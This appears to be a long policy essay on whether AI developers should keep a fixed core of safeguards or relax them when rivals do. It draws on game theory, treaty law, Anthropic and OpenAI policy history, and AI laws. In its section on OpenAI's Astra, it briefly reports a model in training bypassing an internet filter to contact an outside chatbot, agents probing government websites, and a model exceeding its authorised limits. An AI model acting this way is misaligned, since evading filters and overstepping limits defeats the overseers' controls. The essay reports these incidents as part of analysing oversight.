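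Since *g* and *p* are the same in both cases, the partial threat deters better whenever its credibility multiplied by (1 − *k*) is greater than the full threat's credibility. Here 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than 0.3. The core could remove up to two-thirds of the punishment before losing this advantage. If it removed three-quarters, the critical discount factor would be 0.75, worse than the full threat's 0.69.

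The probabilities are invented, and if rivals thought the full threat was 60% likely to be carried out, it would deter more than the half threat. There is some reason to doubt they would think so. Altman brought releases forward after DeepSeek's success, so a threat to move faster is easy to believe. But OpenAI paused training in 2026 at a competitive disadvantage, so it is harder to believe the company would drop its protection against catastrophe to punish a rival.

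Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out the first makes the rest more believable. A developer could loosen its refusals on borderline security requests soon after confirming a rival's breach. Rivals would then know that it was serious about loosening the other safeguards in its conditional layer. This wouldn't make a threat to drop biological safeguards believable, but a developer that keeps those safeguards in its fixed core doesn't make that threat.

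### When the rival keeps its advantage

The calculations so far assume that a rival gains from dropping its safeguards only once, even if nobody punishes it. That is optimistic, because a rival that stops monitoring its models saves computing power every month.

If the gain lasts, the punishment has to cancel it before causing any loss. Full retaliation takes the rival from +*g* to −*p* in each later period, a swing of *g* + *p*, or 10 in the example. With a fixed core and some doubt about the threat, the expected swing falls to *q*(1 − *k*)(*g* + *p*). The critical discount factor is *g* divided by this swing. If the swing is no larger than *g*, the rival comes out ahead however patient it is.

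| Threat | Rival gains once | Rival gains every period |
|---|---|---|
| Full, certain | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half, certain | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| One-quarter, certain | 0.73 | Never deters |
| Full, 30% believed | 0.69 | Never deters |
| Half, 90% believed | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| One-quarter, 90% believed | 0.75 | Never deters |

The rule for comparing two threats doesn't change, and the half threat still beats the doubtful full one. But a lasting gain makes small threats much weaker. A core that removes 60% or more of the swing ends deterrence, even if the rival is certain that the developer would respond. This column is more realistic for OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival and so couldn't cancel the whole advantage.

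The length of the punishment also matters. A permanent one is hard to defend, because a developer that never restores its safeguards gives the rival no reason to restore its own. If the developer relaxed its safeguards for only one period, the full threat would require a discount factor of at least 0.67, and the half threat would never work, since a loss of 3 can't outweigh a gain of 4. With two periods, the full threat would require at least 0.46 and the half threat at least 0.76. A developer that promises to restore its safeguards when the rival does should therefore wait a set time after the rival's return, because otherwise the rival could cheat briefly and lose very little.

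Every version of the threat is weaker when the developer is slow to notice a breach. If a rival gains 4 per period for the three periods before the developer finds out, then loses 6 per period, the critical discount factor rises from 0.40 to 0.74 for the full threat and from 0.57 to 0.83 for the half threat. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for companies that keep new models internal for a fixed time before releasing them. When the risk is in the middle range, the companies can sustain a slower pace only if this lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

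The clause works better for safeguards that outsiders can observe, such as a released model's refusals, than for hidden ones such as weight security. The threat to relax safeguards therefore works best against competitors' lapses in misuse safeguards. Relaxing the easiest parts of the conditional layer, such as refusal margins, would respond directly to those lapses.

### More than one rival

Most developers have several rivals, but a developer can relax the same safeguard only once, so a rival's restraint saves it from the punishment only if no other rival triggers the clause. Suppose a rival is one of five, and each of the other four has a 10% chance of triggering the clause anyway. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The rival's expected loss from a breach therefore falls from 6 to about 3.9, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If each of the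 others has a 30% chance, the critical discount factor rises to about 0.74.

Anthropic's rule for matching careful competitors has this problem in a stronger form. A rival benefits if Anthropic has to delay its models to build safeguards, and would lose this benefit by becoming careless. But one careless company is enough to end Anthropic's obligation, and after that the other rivals lose nothing by becoming careless too.

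A developer could limit the damage by relaxing its safeguards in steps, a little for the first careless rival and further for each additional one. Each rival's decision would then still affect what the developer did next.

### A rival that prefers a world without safeguards

The threat assumes that the rival would rather both companies be careful than neither. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which this isn't always true. In each round, the two players earn 1 each if both choose the safe option and 2 each if both choose the unsafe one. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better when both defect than when both cooperate, so answering an unsafe choice with another unsafe choice gives the opponent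 an outcome it prefers to mutual safety.

The chance of losing everything changes this. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as players, every unsafe choice raises a player's risk of losing its whole payoff to a setback at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who has progressed furthest wins a prize, which tied players share. Two players who are always safe get 59 each on average. Two who are always unsafe get 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid the setback. The payoffs imply a prize of 100, so a player who is always unsafe against one who is always safe would get about 122 before allowing for the setback.

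| Setback risk for a player who is always unsafe | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against an opponent who stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 30% | 59 | 48 | 85 |

At a risk of 30%, matching an unsafe opponent punishes it by reducing its payoff from 85 to 48, below the 59 it would have earned by staying safe. At 10%, matching reduces the payoff only to 61, so the opponent still does better than if it had stayed safe. Matching stops being a punishment when the risk falls below about 13%. A competitor-conditional clause can therefore deter a rival that thinks carelessness is dangerous for itself, but not one that thinks the danger is slight. Against a rival that isn't deterred, a fixed core helps because it limits how far the developer lowers its own safeguards in response.

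### Answering in a different area

A developer with a fixed core could respond to a breach in one area by loosening safeguards in another. If a rival dropped its biological safeguards, for example, the developer could keep its own and loosen its cybersecurity safeguards. The economists Bernheim and Whinston analysed such links in 1990 for companies that compete in several markets. If the markets are alike, linking them achieves nothing, because a company that expects punishment everywhere will cheat everywhere, and its gains grow as fast as its losses. If the markets differ, a strong threat in one can make up for a weak threat in another.

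Suppose a rival gains 4 by dropping its biological safeguards and faces no punishment, because the developer's own biological safeguards are in the core. If it drops its cybersecurity safeguards, it gains only 1 and loses 9 in every later period from the developer's response. If the developer treats the two areas separately, nothing deters the rival in biology, while the critical discount factor in cybersecurity is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If the developer instead answers any breach by relaxing its cybersecurity safeguards, the rival's best way to cheat is to drop both, gaining 5 and losing 9 in every later period. The critical discount factor for both areas together is then 5/14, or 0.36. The threat in cybersecurity is stronger than needed to deter cheating there, so it can deter cheating in biology as well.

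If the developer in this example dropped its cybersecurity safeguards, it would be the first to give attackers an unguarded model for hacking, because the rival has kept its own. OpenAI's clause rules this out by limiting any adjustment to the area of the breach. That limit is sensible even though it weakens deterrence.

Cross-area responses are more attractive if they don't involve safeguards. A developer could stop sharing safety research with the careless rival, cut its prices in the rival's best market or publish what it knows about the lapse. These responses would mainly harm the rival, so the developer could threaten them without weakening its core. Responses that require several developers to act together could raise competition-law problems.

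### A rival that is afraid

Some rivals may drop their safeguards because they expect the developer to do so first and don't want to be the only careful company left. A stronger threat makes these rivals more likely to drop theirs.

Suppose that dropping its safeguards early would do 1 unit of harm to a nervous rival's reputation and safety, but would halve the rival's loss if the developer later relaxed its own safeguards. If the developer could relax everything, the rival would lose 6 units if caught unprepared, so moving early would reduce its loss by 3. It would move early if it thought the chance of the developer relaxing was above one in three. If a fixed core halved the possible loss to 3, moving early would reduce the loss by only 1.5, and the rival would wait unless it thought the chance was above two in three.

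The fixed core therefore halves both the punishment for a rival tempted to cheat and the loss that a nervous rival fears. The two developers in the earlier example weren't cheating. They slid down the scale because they misjudged each other, and a published floor would have stopped them at a known level, provided that each believed the other's promise. The threat of punishment also works only if rivals believe it, but the promise is easier to believe because it only requires a company to keep a safeguard it already has, while the threat requires a company to harm itself to punish someone.

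### What treaties exempt from retaliation

States have faced the same choice when they write treaties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one side of a two-party treaty commits a "material breach", the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with many members, if one member's breach radically changes the position of all, as cheating on an arms limit might, the others may each suspend their own obligations.

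Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals against them. Switzerland proposed it during the conference. If one army abuses its prisoners, the other must still treat its prisoners properly, because they didn't break the rule and would be the ones to suffer.

The Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, contain a similar list for countermeasures, steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state takes in response to another state's wrongdoing. Article 50 doesn't allow countermeasures to affect the ban on the use of force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other rules from which no state may depart. The responding state must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and any procedure it has agreed for settling disputes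 with the other state. The case for keeping risk reports in the core is similar, since the two sides most need a working channel during a dispute.

Safeguards against biological weapons fit the humanitarian exception well, because members of the public, who have done nothing to trigger the clause, would suffer if a developer dropped them. This is a reason to keep such safeguards fixed whether or not a threat to drop them would deter anyone.

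States apply the law less unconditionally than Article 60(5) suggests. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* describes how states removed the open forms of reciprocity when they revised the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War, including reprisals and the rule that a treaty applied only if every state in the war had joined it. But *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that reciprocity still strongly influences how states interpret and apply these laws, and that in some cases they may suspend a rule when the enemy breaks it. So even when a treaty exempts a rule from reciprocity, states may still expect retaliation if they break it.

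The London Naval Treaty of 1930 combined a conditional layer with a fixed core. Part III limited the warships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Under Article 21, the "escalator clause", a member could exceed the limits if it believed that new construction by an outside power materially affected its security. It had to notify the other members of the increase and the reasons for it, and they could then make proportionate increases. Each state, like OpenAI, judged for itself whether the trigger had occurred, but unlike OpenAI it had to state the size of the change.

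The escalator clause could also spread a buildup to states that had no quarrel with each other. If Britain built more ships because of France, the United States and Japan could build more because of Britain. Each increase had to be "proportionate", but no article limited the total.

Part IV of the same treaty barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The escalator clause didn't apply to this rule. When the limits on warships were about to expire, the preamble of the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* noted that Part IV would not expire with them.

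The fixed submarine rule stayed in force longer than the rest of the treaty, but Germany broke it in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Exempting a rule from a treaty's escalator clause doesn't stop states from abandoning it when they think their survival is at stake.

### Evidence from twentieth-century wars

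The best statistical evidence on whether reciprocity sustains rules comes from the political scientist James Morrow. Morrow and Jo (2006) compiled a dataset on compliance with the laws of war in twentieth-century wars between states. Each entry covers one state's conduct towards one enemy, in one war, on one of nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners or the use of chemical weapons.

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a set of draft book chapters by Morrow, gives the overall record of compliance, sorted into four levels. Of the 947 cases with direct evidence or a firm basis for coding, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none. The two sides of a conflict were at exactly the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases, and no more than one level apart in over 90%.

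Two enemies could behave alike without responding to each other, for example because both found it easy to do without chemical weapons. So Morrow also used a statistical model that controlled for the issue and other factors, such as the type of government and the balance of power. Each side's conduct also influences the other's, which can exaggerate the apparent effect, so he replaced the enemy's actual conduct with an estimate designed to be free of that feedback. The patterns he reports appeared in every version of the analysis, including the one that left out the weakest data.

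In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow reports that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to other states. Compliance was lower on issues that gave individual soldiers more scope to break the rules. It was best for chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers can use only if their commanders supply them, and worst for the treatment of civilians.

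Morrow attributes this to the noise that individual violations create. If a soldier kills a prisoner against orders, the enemy may take it for policy and retaliate, and the two sides can spiral into abandoning the rule. AI developers face similar noise. A rival's model may give dangerous answers because the rival dropped its safeguards or because someone found a jailbreak that the rival hasn't yet fixed. A clause that responds to the answers alone could start a spiral over a bug, so a developer should confirm that a rival has chosen to drop its misuse safeguards before relaxing any of its own.

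The record on chemical weapons weakens the case for a fixed core. Several states, including Britain and France, joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons in war, on the condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy that broke it. They reserved the right to retaliate in kind, yet this is the rule that states have kept best. A threat to abandon a rule entirely can evidently coexist with strong restraint, although the rarity of accidental or misread violations may explain much of that restraint.

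Gas used in retaliation would have hit the army or country that used it first. But if a developer answers a rival's lapse by dropping its own biological safeguards, the harm falls on whoever happens to be near the attack. That makes the threat weaker as a punishment and harder to justify.

Morrow opens his draft with a case in which retaliation fell on the wrong people. In 1942 Japan passed a law that allowed captured airmen to be executed for raids on Japan. An officer later testified that the law was meant to prevent further raids, but they continued. On 15 August 1945, when there were no more raids to deter, officers at Fukuoka executed 17 captured American airmen after hearing the emperor announce the surrender.

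Public opinion may also make a one-sided promise harder to keep. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same. By analogy, a developer's customers and employees might be less willing to accept the burden of a safeguard once a rival has dropped it.

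Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, finds that violations tend to come early in a war. If developers behave the same way, they would be most tempted to drop a safeguard when a new capability first offered a chance to pull ahead, before anyone had seen whether the others would carry out their threats.

The finding on joint ratification may be the most useful one for AI companies. Morrow and Jo attribute the effect to a treaty's clarity about which acts count as violations. Frontier developers have no equivalent, so a rival can't be sure which of its actions would trigger another company's clause. A shared definition of a breach would strengthen any threat, including the small one that remains after a developer fixes its core.

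## Whether a declared core holds under pressure

No developer appears to have publicly relaxed a safeguard under a clause that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, and it has not done so. Anthropic wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

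An unused clause doesn't necessarily show restraint. OpenAI can consider rivals' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, without announcing an exception. A company can also rewrite its policy without any evidence about a rival. Anthropic has rewritten its policy often enough to give some idea of how long a promise to keep certain safeguards might last.

### Eight days before ASL-3

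Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it had to protect against: highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On 14 May, version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

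Anthropic thought that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model, and that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by AI systems. It also argued that too few employees could steal the model to make much difference to the risk.

One employee who stole a model and published it would give everyone an unguarded copy, so the damage one thief could do matters more than the number of employees who could steal it. The argument therefore depends on jailbreaks being much more likely than insider theft, which becomes less true as classifiers improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance is 10% for a serious jailbreak and 1% for insider theft. Insiders then account for about a tenth of the combined risk. If better classifiers cut the chance of a jailbreak to 1%, insiders account for half.

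The timing also raises doubts. Anthropic may have understood the standard properly only when it prepared to meet it, or it may have lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it in time. The published reasons fit either explanation.

### Rewrites that had little to do with rivals

The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists several other commitments that the company loosened or dropped.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
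|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, up from three | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Basic security no longer had to stop others from copying a model by training on its answers | Models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the present one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
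| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Jailbreaks and sabotage were the likelier dangers |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Stopping alone could let careless developers set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely |

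Only the February 2026 change was about competitors. A fixed core that only ruled out lowering safeguards in response to competitors would have allowed the other changes.

Some of the reasons are good. Testing a model thoroughly twice a year may well be better than hastily testing it four times. Anthropic also tightened parts of the policy in the same period. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose every redaction in the public versions of the reports. A rule against any change would have blocked these improvements too.

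A notice period for changes that weaken a safeguard would be more practical. If Anthropic had needed to wait 90 days, the May 2025 change would have taken effect on 12 August, so the company would have had to meet the stricter standard when it released Claude Opus 4, postpone the release, or openly break its policy. The trust could decide which changes count as weakening. At present the board only has to consult the trust before it changes the policy.

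### What happened when Astra became Critical

OpenAI's rule that it must halt development of a Critical-level model until it has specified adequate safeguards faced its first test in 2026.

Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced the two-week pause described earlier, which covered the training that prepares models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September.

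OpenAI can reasonably claim to have followed the rule. It slowed down when it first suspected that the model was Critical, strengthened its controls and then continued. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so it didn't treat competition as a reason to offer them to everyone.

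But by the time OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, it had already restarted the large run. It had also decided for itself what counted as a Critical safeguard and whether its own measures qualified. It hadn't published the updated framework that was supposed to come before any model reached that level, so outsiders had no written standard to check the decision against.

The safeguards soon looked inadequate to OpenAI too. On 20 September, less than three weeks after the classification, a model in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's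 agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards.

The rule to halt at Critical therefore had some effect, but it didn't ensure that the safeguards were good enough. The September pause was OpenAI's reaction to an incident that the monitoring system had caught.

### Restraint after a failure

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind competitors. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

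These decisions are weaker evidence of a firm core than they first appear. After the breach in July, OpenAI faced possible investigations, angry customers and closer press coverage, so carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for paying customers as well as public safety. OpenAI may have shelved the model mainly for safety reasons, but a company that cared only about its business might have done the same.

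Governments imposed some of 2026's delays, so those delays don't show what a company would do by choice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. US officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

### Restraint without an incident

Anthropic's decisions in November are a better test because its six-week delay to pretraining didn't follow any incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said there wasn't a credible concern about an incident either.

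The company also held back models it had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it improved its monitoring.

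Anthropic's fixed core probably didn't require any of this. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and nothing suggests that its newer ones had fallen below that level. It paused because more capable models needed better classifiers. So in November it did more than its published minimum, just as OpenAI's September pause went further than the rule about Critical models.

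Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's announcement. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as offering frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. According to Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*, Google reported that Neon ranked first on a leading index of coding agents and third on a general index of model ability. Google charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

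However, a competitor-conditional clause is about a different kind of pressure, in which a rival gets ahead by dropping its safeguards. Google said that Neon had safeguards against severe misuse, and it planned to offer a cybersecurity version to trusted defenders. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Google had dropped a protection to get ahead. Anthropic kept its safeguards when a rival released a strong product, but this case doesn't show whether it would keep them if a rival gained an advantage by being careless.

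Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story. This isn't clear evidence that investors reward caution, because they may have been reacting to what Claude could do. Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software from outside suppliers. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also afford a delay more easily than one that is running out of money.

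Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Critics were less impressed than investors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collected hostile reactions, including one that contrasted Amodei's call for government limits with Google's apparent willingness to carry on. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that its choice is sometimes determined by outside forces in ways that aren't obvious. He also questions Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, so the promise might never take effect even if he meant it.

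### How much a pause reveals

A pause is stronger evidence of commitment when a less committed company would be less likely to pause. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be firm (it would keep its core under real pressure) or flexible (it wouldn't). The table uses invented probabilities to show how much a pause should change that estimate.

| What the company does | Chance if firm | Chance if flexible | Probability that it is firm, after the pause |
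|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses after a public breach | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Pauses with no incident | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Pauses with no incident, but gains politically | 40% | 30% | 57% |

Almost any company would pause after a public breach, so outsiders learn very little from such a pause. They learn much more from an unforced one, unless the company has another reason for it. Anthropic was asking for legislation in the same essay, and Johnson interprets the delay as partly a way to nudge other developers towards a larger halt. That aim is respectable, but it could make even a company with flexible safeguards more willing to accept a six-week delay.

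The most informative case would be a developer that was clearly behind, had no recent incident, and made a large sacrifice to keep a safeguard that a rival had dropped. None of the known cases meets all three conditions. Several cases involving smaller sacrifices would still help, especially if outsiders could see what the developer gave up.

The rewrites are also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic published its changes with a list of differences, and a company that intended to ignore its policy would have had less reason to rewrite it. But the most important promise in the old policy, to pause unless safeguards were adequate, lasted less than two and a half years. The new core could be easier to keep because it mostly consists of things Anthropic already does, though the company hasn't yet had to defend it against a careless rival.

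### Putting the core into law

If a company can rewrite its own core safeguards, one solution is to have someone else set them. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and by June Amodei was calling for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

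A law could settle whether a rival's carelessness excuses a developer's own. Existing laws and codes do this only in part.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

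A company that signs must set out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may develop, release or use a model only if the risks meet its criteria. Otherwise it must reduce them before going ahead, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. This resembles the promise Anthropic gave up, except that a signatory can't cancel it by rewriting a voluntary policy.

The company still chooses the criteria. It could try to define acceptable risk partly by comparison with rivals' models, though it would have to justify that definition to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules. The office could reject the definition, but the Code doesn't set a maximum level of risk that would clearly rule it out.

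The Code is more specific about weight security. A developer must name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for states. The Code doesn't specify how sophisticated those insiders might be, so Anthropic's narrower ASL-3 standard doesn't necessarily conflict with it. The developer must keep up its security until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

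The security commitment has one exemption based on other companies' models, which covers any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A developer can therefore stop protecting a model if a rival publishes a better one, but not just because a rival protects its weights badly. This is close to the rule suggested earlier, under which a developer protects each model until an equally capable one is public. The Code is slightly stricter, because a model that only matches a public one still needs protection. But it doesn't make clear whether developers should compare models overall or on each dangerous ability, so a model that is weaker overall but better at biology might be exempt.

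The Code also lets a developer do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, so a careless rival's model wouldn't qualify. In practice, the reference will usually be one of the developer's own models.

### California and New York

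California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

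SB 53 makes a declared core legally binding for as long as the developer keeps it in its framework, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. If the framework includes a clause that lets the developer relax safeguards when competitors do, the developer can use that clause without breaking the law. Without such a clause, a rival's conduct doesn't excuse departing from the framework. The developer can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

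SB 53 also stops a developer from pointing to a competitor's chatbot to show that information is already available. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, such as in an encyclopedia, but another AI model of this kind does not count as a source.

A company may choose which promises to put under SB 53. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law, and its voluntary policy doesn't use California's definition of catastrophic risk. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the promises in a voluntary policy. OpenAI's SB 53 framework could be firmer than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If relaxing a safeguard breached the SB 53 framework, the competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework would be no defence under the law.

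New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and works much like California's law. Companies must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A rival's conduct can excuse a lower safeguard only if the company's own framework allows it. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also barred companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The ban would have created a legal core that companies couldn't edit, though a developer might still have argued that its risk was reasonable compared with its rivals'.

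### The White House accord

In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

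The accord is voluntary, so a company that abandoned it because a rival had done so would face no legal penalty. Its main value for a fixed core may be that rivals made the same promises on the same day. If one of them removed its outside auditor, the others could at least identify the breach, which they can rarely do with one another's safety frameworks.

### Rules that don't depend on rivals

Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they would have to publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and audit companies. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer. The law would also impose the waiting period discussed earlier. Authorities could block the training or use of a model that had reached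 a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

The last principle is closest to a legal fixed core because the required protection would depend on what the model could do, not on what competitors did. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking models that lack safeguards because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A developer that finished its safeguards early could then proceed, whereas a limit on computing power would slow all developers, careful or not.

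His proposals don't include an exception for a careless rival. But regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, and they would have to decide whether that meant absolute or marginal risk. If they considered only the risk a model added, a company could still defend a weak safeguard by pointing to a competitor. A law meant to create a core would need to settle this in its text.

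Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. Rivals' conduct would have some influence on that liability, because American courts often treat common industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but following that practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugboat owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer would face the same argument if it dropped a safeguard because everyone else had.

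Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared standards would also keep careful companies from falling behind. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building a model that exceeded an agreed level of ability. OpenAI suggests measuring that level partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that different companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, so a company that exceeded one might face no consequences.

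A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September proposes a step companies could take sooner. It calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI, with independent checks, while governments work on their own rules. A joint agreement could define a breach and appoint someone to confirm it. But it could also let one member's breach release the others, as in the treaties described earlier, so the companies would have to exempt the core explicitly.

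### What a law can't guarantee

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. In comments that Freedom Bunker quotes, he complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI systems behave well and none on the officials who could shut them down. He also expects large developers to write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. Amodei proposes to regulate only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms wouldn't have to comply at first. But a growing firm could face heavy requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

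Regulators could also be too lenient. An official under pressure to keep up with another country might accept the same argument that a company makes about a careless rival. Laws are harder to change than company policies, but New York's legislators weakened their AI law before it took effect.

An American law also wouldn't directly bind developers in other countries. If a foreign company dropped its safeguards, American companies would still have to keep theirs, and they might ask Congress for an exception. Amodei wants export controls to preserve the American lead, and international cooperation to reduce the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions. If he's right, the United States could have a legal core for now without losing its lead, but the core would be hardest to maintain if that lead shrank.

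Federal AI safety legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Otherwise, a weak national law could override the state requirements that already hold companies to their published frameworks, leaving the core safeguards less secure.
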